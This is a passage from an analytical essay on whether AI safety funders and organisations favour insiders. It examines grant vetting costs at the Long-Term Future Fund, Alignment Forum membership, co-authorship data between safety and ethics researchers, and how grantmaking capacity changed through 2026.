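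A PhD also doesn't show whether a researcher would keep a dangerous result secret when publishing it would help their career, and people who study existential risks may come across such results. In 2019, many effective altruists were too young to have a track record, so an employer that insisted on one would have excluded much of the movement.

The post suggested that some organisations could hire many unproven people, expect most of them to be a bad fit, and rely on a few great successes. It acknowledged that Rocket Internet, which started many businesses and closed the failures, got a terrible reputation for repeatedly laying off people it had just hired.

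The post also proposed long apprenticeships. Ordinary companies avoid these because a rival can poach the trainee once the expensive part of the training is over. A donor who supports several charities with the same aim loses little if someone trained at one leaves for another, so the donor could afford to pay for the training.

A commenter named Peter wrote that reliable work-sample tests and interviews let him hire fairly confidently without giving credentials much weight. He was asked in another comment why he should be able to hire better than almost every company, since companies would usually choose a candidate with a ten-year record over an equally skilled new graduate, and many use work tests too. The author granted that the post had assumed efficient markets. If companies overvalue credentials out of caution or habit, a charity could hire better than they do just by testing people.

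A Lark, in *A Lark's Shortform*, reported that recruiters for effective altruist organisations often called university credentials a useful proxy, acknowledging that good candidates existed without them but were harder to identify. A Lark pointed them to a database of skilled American job-seekers without traditional degrees, which would make such candidates easier to find if recruiters trusted it. At least one organisation already considers other evidence, including published writing, when it evaluates applicants to its programmes, according to *How to signal competence in your early stage career* (2023).

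None of these posts gives figures, and none is specifically about AI safety. There is little public data on where the field's fellows, grantees and hires studied or previously worked. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker. METR is a single organisation, though, and a former job at one of these places could have helped a candidate either as a credential or as a connection.

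Even a complete list of the universities that fellows attended wouldn't show whether a training programme favours elite degrees. If half the fellows came from a few famous universities, the programme might favour those universities, or their students might apply in greater numbers or do better on the tests. It would be more informative to compare applicants with the same score on the same work test and see whether those with elite degrees got in more often. A programme that keeps its application records could easily do this.

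The limited evidence also shows that credentials don't guarantee entry, since the job-seeker with the outstanding academic record made 20 unsuccessful applications.

### Distance from academia

Critics can argue without contradiction that the field both overvalues elite degrees and undervalues professors. Anyone can recognise a famous university's name, but a publication record is only useful to an evaluator who can judge the papers. Much of AI safety has its own training programmes, funders and places to publish, so its evaluators may never have needed to learn to judge an academic's work.

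Transformer's article is the fullest account of these separate institutions. It reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which helps explain why the field depends so heavily on effective altruist donors. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. A small group of similar donors also funds MATS and another training programme, ARENA.

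The field's organizations are linked by people as well as money. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. By the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many of the field's funders and researchers live and work within a few miles of each other around San Francisco and Berkeley. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess people he already knew.

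The article discloses that its subject is the main funder of the publication it appeared in. It reports that people generally seemed to handle these ties in good faith, and notes that academics often marry each other too. It warns that such a close group could mistake its shared opinions for facts. The ties show how well insiders know one another, but not that anyone turned academics away. Some of Coefficient Giving's money went to universities.

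The separation does seem to waste effort. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have complained about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. They say the newcomers don't engage with the established conferences and so reinvent existing methods. An academic in that area would have spotted the duplication if somebody had shown her the work.

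#### Why researchers stayed out of academic venues

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside academia why they don't publish in academic venues. According to Transformer, they tend to give him three reasons: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to do it. But Krueger described his own post, *Publish or perish*, as a stylised recounting of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these reasons are.

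Krueger told the researchers that they were ignoring people they had never met who might have valuable expertise. He concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read and judge. He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish become gatekeepers, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to them, and that they never have to face more skilled competitors. In a footnote, Krueger said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, only pointing out their incentives.

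Commenters found it hard to believe that posting on forums shuts outsiders out, since anyone can read a forum post for free, while many journals charge for access. One thought the researchers were sincere in saying that writing for academia wasn't worth the time, though they may have exaggerated somewhat because the process is so tedious. Another estimated that getting results into a machine learning conference would cut some people's research progress by half or more.

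A commenter who writes for both kinds of venue agreed with Krueger. The commenter argued that people easily convince themselves they are making progress when academic reviewers would quickly recognise that their work is incomplete or repeats something they had never heard of. According to a later comment, the community moved significantly towards academic publishing in the two years after the post.

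The free posts are a good answer to the charge that researchers hide their work. But they do little to help an academic whose own papers are unknown to the grantmakers who read those posts.

#### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of the rationalist site LessWrong, is one of the main places where those people read and write. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a complaint from 2021, describes its author's attempt to join. The author, a PhD student working on interpretability, applied twice in 2020 and got no reply. The author reached a moderator only because a collaborator, Owen Shen, was already a member and happened to know one.

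A third application also got no reply. When the pair published their review of recent interpretability research on the forum, Shen had to post it and handle the comments. A moderator then declined to make the author a member, and nobody on the team turned out to be responsible for promoting people. The author warned that a system so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club.

A member of the forum's team apologised and explained the policy. The team never meant to reply to applications, and used them only to inform occasional rounds of invitations. Members can promote other people's posts to the forum, so the team chose them as it would choose curators. Almost all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the forum said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because they expected poor discussion. Trial memberships would need far more moderation than the team could provide.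 Another person involved in the design said the standards were opaque "by necessity", since it is hard to know who is suitable.

The forum's moderators were thus as short of time as the grantmakers, but they weren't giving out money. Outsiders could already post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote the post to the forum. The author objected that this left them waiting, with no way to ask for a decision. The author had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum.

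Non-members have been able to submit work directly for review since August 2021, according to the forum's guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Full membership remained very selective, with between 50 and 100 members. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify, even for someone doing "really great work". People were likely to be invited only after several members had become excited about their research.

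Transformer quotes the forum's demanding membership rule but doesn't mention that non-members can submit posts, which makes the forum sound more closed than it is. A professor can submit a post and have it reviewed in a few days, much faster than an academic conference would review an alignment researcher's paper.

### What the co-authorship figures measure

Critics of the field's insularity can also cite a large statistical study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which examined how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They used "safety" to mean work on keeping powerful systems under control and avoiding catastrophe, and "ethics" to mean work on present harms such as bias and unfairness.

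They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were for safety keywords, so a paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and a paper with only ethics keywords scored 0. They then scored authors based on their papers. Finally, they dropped authors with only one paper and mapped co-authorship among the remaining 4,564.

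Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% stayed within one field. If people had picked co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have done so. The rate was 73.5% among links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. These two rates are lower because a link between the fields counts against both. The figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields.

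The divide is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. It labels authors using the same papers that link them to each other. When two people write a pure safety paper together, they become linked and both move closer to the safety label, so some of the separation comes from the method itself. The figures also seem to have no category for authors who work on both subjects, although 51% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed score. Roytburg and Miller appear to have either assigned these authors to one side or left them out.

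Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors sat on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and concluded that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of that dependence would exist however the authors were divided.

Even a perfect measure of separation wouldn't show gatekeeping, which requires someone to seek admission and someone else to refuse it. People usually write papers with colleagues in the same laboratory, or with others who share their question and methods. Botanists and geologists at the same university rarely publish together, but this isn't taken as proof that one group excludes the other. Co-authorship data would look the same whether ethics researchers had asked to join safety projects and been turned away or had never wanted to join.

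The two fields do work very differently. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers and found that 93.8% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, against 68.5% of the ethics papers, and that only about 1% of the safety papers studied people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts about research with human participants and attributed the differences it found largely to incompatible ideas about knowledge and to unfamiliarity with such methods.

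A researcher who interviews people harmed by an AI system would therefore have few natural co-authors in safety, even if everyone welcomed her. She might also face a real barrier if a safety grantmaker didn't recognise interviews as evidence. To detect that barrier, someone would have to look at which proposals funders rejected and why.

The study also examines a different boundary from the one Krueger described. It covers only papers that appeared at academic conferences, and excludes forum posts and preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. It therefore largely misses the safety researchers who avoid academic venues, and who have drawn most of the complaints about insularity.

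### How academics kept their distance

Academics created much of their distance from AI safety themselves. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment and the wider community concerned with existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion.

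Some academics risked losing job offers as well as their colleagues' respect. The PhD student who complained about the Alignment Forum wrote in 2021 that candidates for professorships still avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because they knew it would rule out an offer anywhere except perhaps Berkeley. A young researcher who wanted to work on the subject openly had good reason to seek jobs and grants elsewhere. The people who went elsewhere then hired and funded one another, partly because hardly anyone else was interested.

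LessWrong made the problem worse. Krueger wrote there that some of the site's long-standing claims about how AI systems would reason had convinced established academics that its users were very confident and knew very little. Academics who might have read an argument about alignment in a conference paper were unlikely to take it seriously on a site they had already dismissed.

Researchers also had practical reasons to leave universities, which can't match the computing power of the large AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. These are good reasons to work outside a university and publish quickly, but they don't explain why an organisation outside academia would hesitate to hire an academic who wanted to come.

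Few academics interested in AI safety were once available to funders, so it is hard to claim that insiders simply chose to exclude them. This history is a weaker defence of present practice, because academic opinion has changed. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and funders have many interested academics to choose from.

Some institutions have responded. A Transformer reader argued in the comments on the article that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference and that the UK's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics. The reader added that the institute's £15 million grant programme could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. If so, the programme was limited by money rather than by its evaluators' capacity to assess academic proposals.

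Other researchers are planning a peer-reviewed journal for the field. Their announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, argues that existing journals and conferences serve only parts of alignment research, and that peer review is scarce because individual reviewers have little incentive to do it.

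## The defence: what it costs to evaluate a stranger

A journal would let outsiders show their work to the field, but someone would still have to decide whether to fund or hire them. Defenders of the field's habits say this decision takes much longer than critics suppose when the applicant is a stranger. Their most detailed case comes from a grant round that the Long-Term Future Fund completed in March 2019, the same month Alfrink complained about vetting.

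### The grant round of early 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. A year earlier, a manager at EA Funds lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals for small new projects, so declined to review them and planned to support familiar organisations instead. The 2019 round took open applications and received almost 100. The managers recommended 23, and private donors funded two of these.

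In the forum thread *long term future fund april 2019 grant decisions* (2019), a reader asked why the fund had turned down the other applications. Oliver Habryka, who had written up 14 of the grants, gave as his first reason that some plans seemed good but he couldn't assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have. He thought this was probably why the grants were skewed towards people the team had dealt with before.

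He gave other reasons too. Some applicants hadn't allowed for the harm their project might do, and he didn't think he could convince them of it without a lot of work. Some seemed to have sent the same proposal to many funders, and he couldn't understand some of the proposals. He expected many projects to fail, because they attempted something very ambitious with few resources or because the applicant's earlier work wasn't good enough. He didn't say how many applications fell under each reason, so nobody can tell how many good plans the fund refused because it didn't know the person.

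A commenter replied that living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, shouldn't be a key part of getting a grant. Habryka answered that he had never interacted directly with the recipients of about six of his 14 grants. But he said second-degree connections mattered a lot, and that someone on the team had such a connection for the large majority of applications. Applicants' good judgement in public discussions, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, also mattered. One applicant came with a referral from the economist Tyler Cowen. Habryka had dealt with Cowen only once, by email, but he gave the referral some weight because he admired Cowen's writing and his record as a grantmaker. He would have given it more weight if he had known what standard Cowen applied to referrals.

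This corrects the picture of grantmakers paying their friends, but the grants show that some of these routes were much easier for a stranger to use than others. A stranger with enough free time could do what Alex Turner, a PhD student, had done before Habryka recommended $30,000 for him. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked for feedback early and quickly produced new results that excited researchers whom Habryka trusted. Habryka recommended the grant even though he doubted that Turner's line of research would get far.

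Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with them. He had co-founded a company with one of the three. Habryka recommended $20,000 for a housemate on the advice of a researcher he admired, and acknowledged that he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of the housemate's good judgement. An equally able stranger could not have offered a history of conversations with a manager or a recommendation from someone the manager admired.

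### Five to ten hours each

Habryka's first reason worried Jess Whittlestone, who later thanked the fund for a grant of her own. She thought EA Funds shouldn't appoint managers who lacked the time to vet people they didn't already know. If time was so short, she suggested, the managers could judge proposals blind, looking only at the plan, or assess applicants in a more structured and partly anonymous way, using past achievements and answers to set questions.

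Habryka replied that the managers had spent some time evaluating strangers, but that any funder could do only so much of this. Most grants required a lot of skill from the recipient, and an application form revealed little about that skill. A manager with no other information would need at least five extra hours per applicant, and often ten, to get in touch, hold interviews, collect testimonials and think the case through.

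At that rate, 100 applications would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Habryka gave a total of 250 to 500, which matches the rate only if the managers had already screened out about half the applications. He then said they could probably discard about 50 early, and gave this as a reason to halve the total, so he seems to have counted the same saving twice. He finally estimated that the month-long review would need about two full-time staff. At 2,000 hours a year each, two people work about 333 hours a month, which is within the range of 250 to 500.

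Habryka had estimated what the Centre for Effective Altruism spent on administering grants, and a commenter in the thread calculated that his figures implied a cost of about $85 an hour for staff time.

| Applicants who get the extra hours | Hours | Staff-months | Cost at $85 an hour | Share of $875,150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 500–1,000 | 3–6 | $42,500–$85,000 | 5–10% |
| The 50 left after a first screen | 250–500 | 1.5–3 | $21,250–$42,500 | 2–5% |
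| 20 strangers among those 50 (an assumed number) | 100–200 | 0.6–1.2 | $8,500–$17,000 | 1–2% |

Habryka's estimate assumed an anonymous process, in which the managers would have to investigate every applicant from scratch. Most critics were asking for less. If the team already had some connection to most applicants, it needed the extra hours only for the rest. Nobody published the number of applicants who were complete strangers to the team, but if 20 of the serious applicants were, one person could have vetted them in about a month.

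Whittlestone thought even the larger figure, two people working full-time for a month, was reasonable for distributing nearly $1 million, especially when the aim was to find the most effective ways of influencing the long-term future. Another commenter wanted the fund to spend about 5% of its money on staff, including a permanent secretariat to handle enquiries, follow up with applicants and remove obviously unsuitable proposals.

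The $85 rate is probably too low for this work because it is based on administrators' time, and experts would have to judge the applicants. Even at twice that rate, vetting the 50 serious applicants would have cost less than a tenth of the sum granted. Vetting one stranger would have cost $425 to $850 at the original rate, while Habryka put the administrative overhead of each grant at about $2,000.

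### Why money was not the limit

Habryka's main answer was that the fund couldn't buy the hours it needed, because very few people had a track record of good judgement in this area and nearly all of them had other full-time jobs, often leading organisations. If EA Funds required its managers to vet every stranger properly, they would have to leave, and he expected grant quality to fall drastically.

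Whittlestone thought this suggested a bigger problem. Perhaps the job didn't pay enough, or the community didn't value it enough. And if the fund couldn't find qualified people, perhaps it shouldn't be distributing so much money. Habryka agreed that the movement badly needed more grantmakers, and called finding and training them one of its top priorities. But he didn't think moving money away from the fund would help, because most other funders in the movement gave away even more per evaluator.

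By his estimates, Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing grants and gave away at least $100 million a year, or roughly $5 million to $7 million per person. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had about ten people for $20 million, or $2 million per person. Two people spending a month on $875,150 would each be assessing grants at a rate of about $5.3 million a year. Whittlestone's supposedly impractical demand would therefore have given the fund about as many staff per dollar as Open Philanthropy.

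Habryka said the board spent about 80 hours on the round. If that was all its work, it was allocating about $22 million per full-time evaluator per year. He still thought the fund assessed grants more comprehensively per dollar than almost any other funder in the movement, because its managers also spent a lot of time keeping up with the field. The 80 hours leave out that preparation, which makes each hour of evaluation more useful. But knowing the field well doesn't show whether an unknown applicant is competent, which is the information Habryka said he lacked.

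He was open to hiring a part-time assistant to do background research and interviews, though he wasn't sure who would manage the assistant or whether the benefit would justify the salary. An assistant would have met part of the need, since calling referees and collecting work samples doesn't require a senior manager's judgement. Another commenter defended the status quo, saying that potential full-time grantmakers were generally already doing comparably important work.

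The claim that few people have the required judgement is hard to test, because a fund has to recognise good judgement before it can count the people who have it. When EA Funds later looked for guest managers, it collected recommendations instead of holding an open application, partly because it expected people unknown to its staff and advisers to be considerably harder to vet. Good evaluators may well be rare, but a fund that looks for them this way would also overlook some.

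### Grants that do harm

Habryka rejected the option of funding strangers a fund can't vet. He expected the average grant to be "net negative" if nobody did the extra five to ten hours of checking, meaning that such grants would do more harm than good overall, even if many turned out well.

That is a strong claim. If nine out of ten unvetted grants each did one unit of good, the tenth would have to do more than nine units of harm to make the average negative. Less harm would be enough if Habryka was also counting the good the money could have done elsewhere, but he didn't say whether he was. He gave no figures for how often grants cause harm or how much they cause.

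The fund's report does show what sort of harm he had in mind. One grant was $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, which brought aspiring researchers together for several weeks of online work and nine days in Madrid. Habryka worried that the camp might become the main centre of alignment work in Europe and, if it was run poorly, could cause long-term problems for the field there. Reviews from earlier years suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants. Nicole Ross, from another grant scheme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, feared that bad experiences could drive away talented people and that a residential event might lead to sexual harassment.

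The fund supported the camp anyway. Habryka didn't know any of the organisers very well, but he had talked to past participants and read feedback and testimonials. He wanted to engage with the organisers much more before renewing the grant. He dealt with the risk by gathering evidence about the project, which he could also have done for a project run by strangers.

He was much less thorough when he thought little could go wrong. The smallest grant he recommended was $10,000 for someone to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. It was probably the one he felt least confident about, because he didn't know the applicant well and hadn't had time to look into the positive reviews. He accepted this because the sum was small and the grant seemed unlikely to do much damage.

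The applicant was not a complete stranger, since the fund had already paid for an event they organised. But the same reasoning supports giving strangers small trial grants, as Alfrink later proposed. However, the fund made no grants below $10,000 and sometimes refused applicants for asking for less. One commenter pointed out that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth $2,000 in overhead if the project was good enough.

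The risk of harm is therefore a reason to be cautious, and more cautious about a residential camp than a textbook. It is a reason to prefer acquaintances only if knowing applicants helps the evaluator foresee the harm they might do. Sometimes it does, for instance when she has seen an applicant handle a conflict badly. But a fund can also reduce the risk by paying in instalments or asking an expert to check the plan.

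### Why serious applications fail

Linch Zhang became a part-time guest manager at the fund in 2022 and described the work in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022). He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the fund immediately rejected more than half of its applications because they had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. When the fund rejected an application it had seriously considered, it was usually because it didn't think the applicant suited the project.

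According to Zhang, outsiders often thought the fund didn't support a certain cause or country, when in most cases it hadn't found a suitable applicant there. The proposal might be fine, and its author might make an excellent operations manager or entrepreneur, but the fund wasn't set up to find that out.

If Zhang is right, blind review would remove the information that managers need most. A well-written plan doesn't show whether its author can carry it out, so blind reviewers would sometimes fund people who are better at writing plans than at doing the work. This is a good objection to Whittlestone's first suggestion, blind review, but a much weaker one to her second, structured assessment, which would still look at what applicants had achieved without asking whom they knew.

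Zhang listed three possible causes of a poor fit: weak general competence, a lack of the skills for that project, and "poor vetting on our end". An evaluator will turn someone down if they find evidence that the person is unsuitable, or if they simply fail to find evidence that the person is suitable. Strangers are more likely to be refused for the second reason, but a fund that records only the decision can't tell which reason applied.

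### When another hour is worth spending

Zhang also argued that managers shouldn't spend much time on any one application. They would fund the good ones and refuse the bad ones anyway, so extra work could matter only for borderline applications. Most of these would turn out to be slightly above or below the bar, so a wrong decision would matter little. A few might be very good or very harmful, but further investigation seldom showed which.

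Zhang concluded that an extra hour might improve how the fund used thousands of dollars and still not be worth spending, because the manager could do more good by advising the best applicants, looking for new projects or doing their own research. This answers the $85 calculation better than anything the fund said in 2019, because on this view an hour is worth far more than the wage. The conclusion saddened him, as his own employer had struggled to raise money and he thought applicants in some sense deserved serious consideration. But he believed it would be wrong to give up much better grants for a vague sense of fairness.

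Habryka and Zhang both defended the fund, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. Habryka said that five to ten more hours would make the difference between a harmful grant and a good one, while Zhang said that more time rarely changes the decision. They may have had different applicants in mind. Zhang's argument works best for people a manager already understands well enough to call marginal. When a stranger sends in a good plan, the manager can't tell whether the person is excellent or hopeless, and a few hours of checking could easily settle that. Habryka's description of those applicants implies that he was missing information he knew how to get.

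Zhang had also come to think that evaluating grants mattered less because another funder would probably back the best applicants if his didn't. This is least likely to be true of strangers, because someone unknown to one grantmaker in a small community is probably unknown to the others. Alfrink's post had also described three funders who deferred to a fourth.

### Interviews and working together

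Even if a fund found five hours for a stranger, it would probably spend some of them on an interview, which Habryka considered a poor source of evidence. He described interviews as directly adversarial because the applicant is trying to look as competent as possible and the manager is trying to see past the performance. He thought he learned much more by working on a problem with someone for a few hours.

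Habryka said this in reply to a commenter who had suggested that grantmakers got to know people effortlessly at parties and then reused what they had learned. He said he hardly ever went to parties and found them exhausting. He knew people from working with them over the years on all sorts of projects, and by watching them solve some problems, he learned which others they could solve. Of the fund's managers, only Habryka lived around San Francisco, though the commenter thought most of them did. The fund had deliberately chosen managers whose networks didn't overlap.

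Joint work is the best reason that defenders give for using networks. A manager who has spent two years on a project with an applicant has already done far more than ten hours of vetting, at no cost to the fund, and ignoring this information would be foolish. But the argument covers only people the manager has worked with. It is much weaker for a friend of a friend, and it gives no support to favouring someone for using the right vocabulary.

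Habryka added that the same dynamic explains why work tests usually predict job performance much better than interviews do. A work test lets the evaluator see how a stranger works, much as they would have seen a former colleague work. Work tests take time to design and mark, and the work involved in a research grant is harder to sample than the work involved in a job. Still, a defender who distrusts interviews for this reason should want more work tests, which don't require an introduction.

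Employers make a similar case. Altair, who was building a research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess people he knew than "a random person from the internet". He was surely right, and he had more at stake than a grantmaker who might speak to a grantee twice a year, since he would be working with whoever he chose. But most outsiders have a record that an employer can check. A professor has published papers and former students, and an operations manager has past employers. Checking them takes longer than recalling a conversation, but far less time than assessing someone with no record.

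In the 2019 round, Habryka also argued that trust was slow to build. He recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and was looking for a research role. He thought it was easier to help someone who had already shown skill and trustworthiness find a new place than to find someone completely new, because an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust them. He had read a little of McCaslin's work and found it promising, but said that wasn't why he recommended the grant.

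This argument would favour insiders even if managers had plenty of time. Its strength depends on how those few years are spent. Some of that time presumably goes on learning difficult material, which an outsider can't avoid. But some of it may go on meeting the people whose recommendations count, which is necessary only because funders ask for recommendations. At least one employer in the field has since reported that a senior newcomer picked up the background within weeks.

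### Searching instead of sorting

A newer defence says that critics worry too much about applications in the first place. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advised a new grantmaker to spend less effort on sorting projects near the bar, meaning the point at which a grant is only just worth making. ("LARPing" is live-action role-playing.)

He calculates that if a grantmaker moves $1 million from a project at the bar to a newly found one that does ten times as much good per dollar, the gain is equivalent to an extra $9 million spent at the bar. If she instead rescues a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, or blocks one that is half as good, the gain is equivalent to $500,000. The discovery is therefore worth 18 times as much as the correct decision about a marginal project.

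Stein-Perlman thought grantmakers should probably work out which projects ought to exist and make them happen, instead of waiting for applications. He added that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network. Zhang had made much the same case for active searching in 2022, and suggested that grantmakers could also use it to encourage unusually competent people on the edge of the community.

If the best projects are so much better than the rest, it makes sense to spend less time on borderline applications. But by the same arithmetic, a fund that overlooks one tenfold project because it doesn't know the founder loses as much as it would from 18 wrong decisions at the margin. The calculation is a reason to search hard, but it doesn't show where to search. The argument about where to search rests on Stein-Perlman's remark about networks, which was based on experience. But a grantmaker who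 looks mainly among people she knows will find most of her good ideas there, whether or not strangers have better ones.

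## Could funders and employers have evaluated more people?

A wider search finds more people whom funders and employers don't know, and someone has to evaluate them. Defenders tend to treat the number of people who can do this as nearly fixed, at least in the short run, while critics think funders failed to expand it. The first grantmakers to answer Alfrink in 2019 don't fit neatly into either group.

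### Too few applications, or too much work per grant

Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which had time left over after its first open round. In the comments on *EA is vetting-constrained*, she said she had funded perhaps a quarter of the applications. She was reasonably confident that about half didn't meet the bar, and didn't investigate those further. The remaining quarter felt borderline. She often investigated these, which confirmed her first impression. She thought her area needed more mentoring and active outreach, and planned to publish a request for proposals. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round.

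The low numbers a year later make it harder to believe that there were many good applicants the fund didn't know. A fund new to taking applications could expect a slow start, but a year is a long time for word to spread in a small movement. The borderline cases are weaker evidence, since the same person made the first guess and then checked it. Her fund also supported projects to build the effective altruist movement, and she believed that few people were starting such projects, unlike in other areas.

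Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, called the vetting diagnosis "somewhat directionally correct". She said her organisation had already made some of the easy grants, and each further grant took more effort before she felt comfortable with it. She might have to vet a confusing case or people she didn't know, advise an inexperienced team, persuade a group to change its focus, or find a project to fund. Often a person had a vague idea and needed help with all of this.

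Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving gives a later example of such help in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing time for one experiment. Mendel urged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave him and a colleague $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Faster review of the original application could not have led to that grant.

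If most good grants need this much shaping, an easy way to test strangers' ability would lead to fewer additional grants than critics hope. But the extra work Zabel listed included getting to know unfamiliar people, so the problem critics raised was part of the one she described. She also suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, and said she didn't want to explain why, or couldn't easily. Her reasons may have been good, but critics couldn't assess them.

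Zabel wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors. When a reader asked how someone might become one, someone guessed in reply that the obstacles were management, trust, mentoring and the "vetting of grantmakers". If so, funders lacked people to evaluate applicants partly because they lacked people to vet potential grantmakers. Funders can work on that problem, though, and the person who replied had only recently started thinking about it.

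### The Long-Term Future Fund under load

The Long-Term Future Fund had the opposite problem from Melchin's. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Its acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%, so a shortage of evaluators doesn't always lead to a higher rejection rate. The figures don't show whether the fund's standards fell, because it had far more money by 2023 and its applicants may have improved.

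The fund reported that it evaluated more than 1,000 applications between January 2022 and April 2023 and recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants, mostly with part-time staff. Half of the applicants heard back within 29 days, but the average wait was 54 days because some waited much longer. The fund's website still told applicants they would hear within eight weeks, and typically in four.

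One critic said in 2023 that the fund couldn't "get it together on a basic level". Linch Zhang, who worked there, thought this was fair. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, disagreed because he had heard similar complaints about every other established funder in the movement. The fund was slow by its own standard but probably faster than most institutional funders. An experienced charity fundraiser guessed that even a fund that took two months would be faster than about 80% of them.

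The fund's speed doesn't show how closely it examined applications. Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. Five managers working at that rate all year would have had between 780 and 2,600 hours, or roughly one to three hours for each of the 878 applications, including discussion and correspondence. Habryka had estimated that vetting a stranger took five to ten extra hours, which the fund could have spent on some strangers but not on most.

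#### Bergal's diagnosis

Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, blamed its structure when she stepped down in 2023. Every manager had a main job elsewhere and no formal boss at the fund, so she couldn't count on their time. She had pushed the fund to replace its three rounds a year with rolling applications, which she thought brought in good grants that other funders would have missed. But the change also meant that managers had to track hundreds of separate deadlines instead of setting aside time three times a year. The collapse of FTX in late 2022 brought more applications, and less money in the field made each decision harder.

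Bergal had also become a bottleneck. By default, one manager evaluated an application and she gave the second opinion. Bergal spent more time on each application when the manager was newer, and managers kept leaving to concentrate on their own work. Hiring more people therefore took up senior people's time before it saved any, much as one of Alfrink's commenters had predicted.

She said she was partly responsible for the fund's difficulty in hiring, especially in hiring experts in technical alignment. She wasn't convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, so she hadn't been very good at persuading them to join.

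A former manager who replied to her went further, and thought the fund had recruited "from too narrow of a pool" and that a fair number of people could do the job well, particularly with more time and support. The former manager had declined to return partly because they were sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. This is about as close as an insider comes to saying that the fund could have built more capacity, though the former manager admitted never having done the hiring.

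#### Part-time by design

Parikh gave a different account in *Closing the LTFF*, when the fund shut in August 2026. He wrote that part of the fund's thesis had been to rely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. He argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work they fund and seldom understand an area well enough to back a promising idea that others look down on.

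That could well be right, and if so, it would help outsiders with unpopular ideas. But it means the fund's shortage of hours was partly a tradeoff it had accepted. Bergal also treated the arrangement as a defect, so the fund's leaders didn't agree on what they had been trying to build.

EA Funds has now moved to full-time staff. Its new Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head and is hiring a full-time associate who will spend more than 80% of the job on grantmaking. EA Funds credits a similar change for the recent success of its animal welfare fund. The new fund accepts applications at any time and usually expects to make grants below $150,000. It starts with only about $1 million, and the old fund had roughly $3.7 million left when it closed, so a large staff would not need long to allocate either sum.

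### Hiring grantmakers in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving now accounts for most of the money and most of the complaints about a lack of evaluators. Its technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024, and Mendel expected more than $140 million for 2025. The team had three grant investigators at the end of 2025. Julian Hazell, who left the organisation's AI governance team in early 2026, estimated with low confidence that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate AI safety grants worldwide.

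| Funder | Evaluators | Money in the year | Money per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all causes, 2019 (Habryka's estimate) | 15–20 | at least $100 million | about $5–7 million |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, 2025 | 3 | over $140 million | about $47 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 12, temporary | $34.3 million | about $2.9 million |
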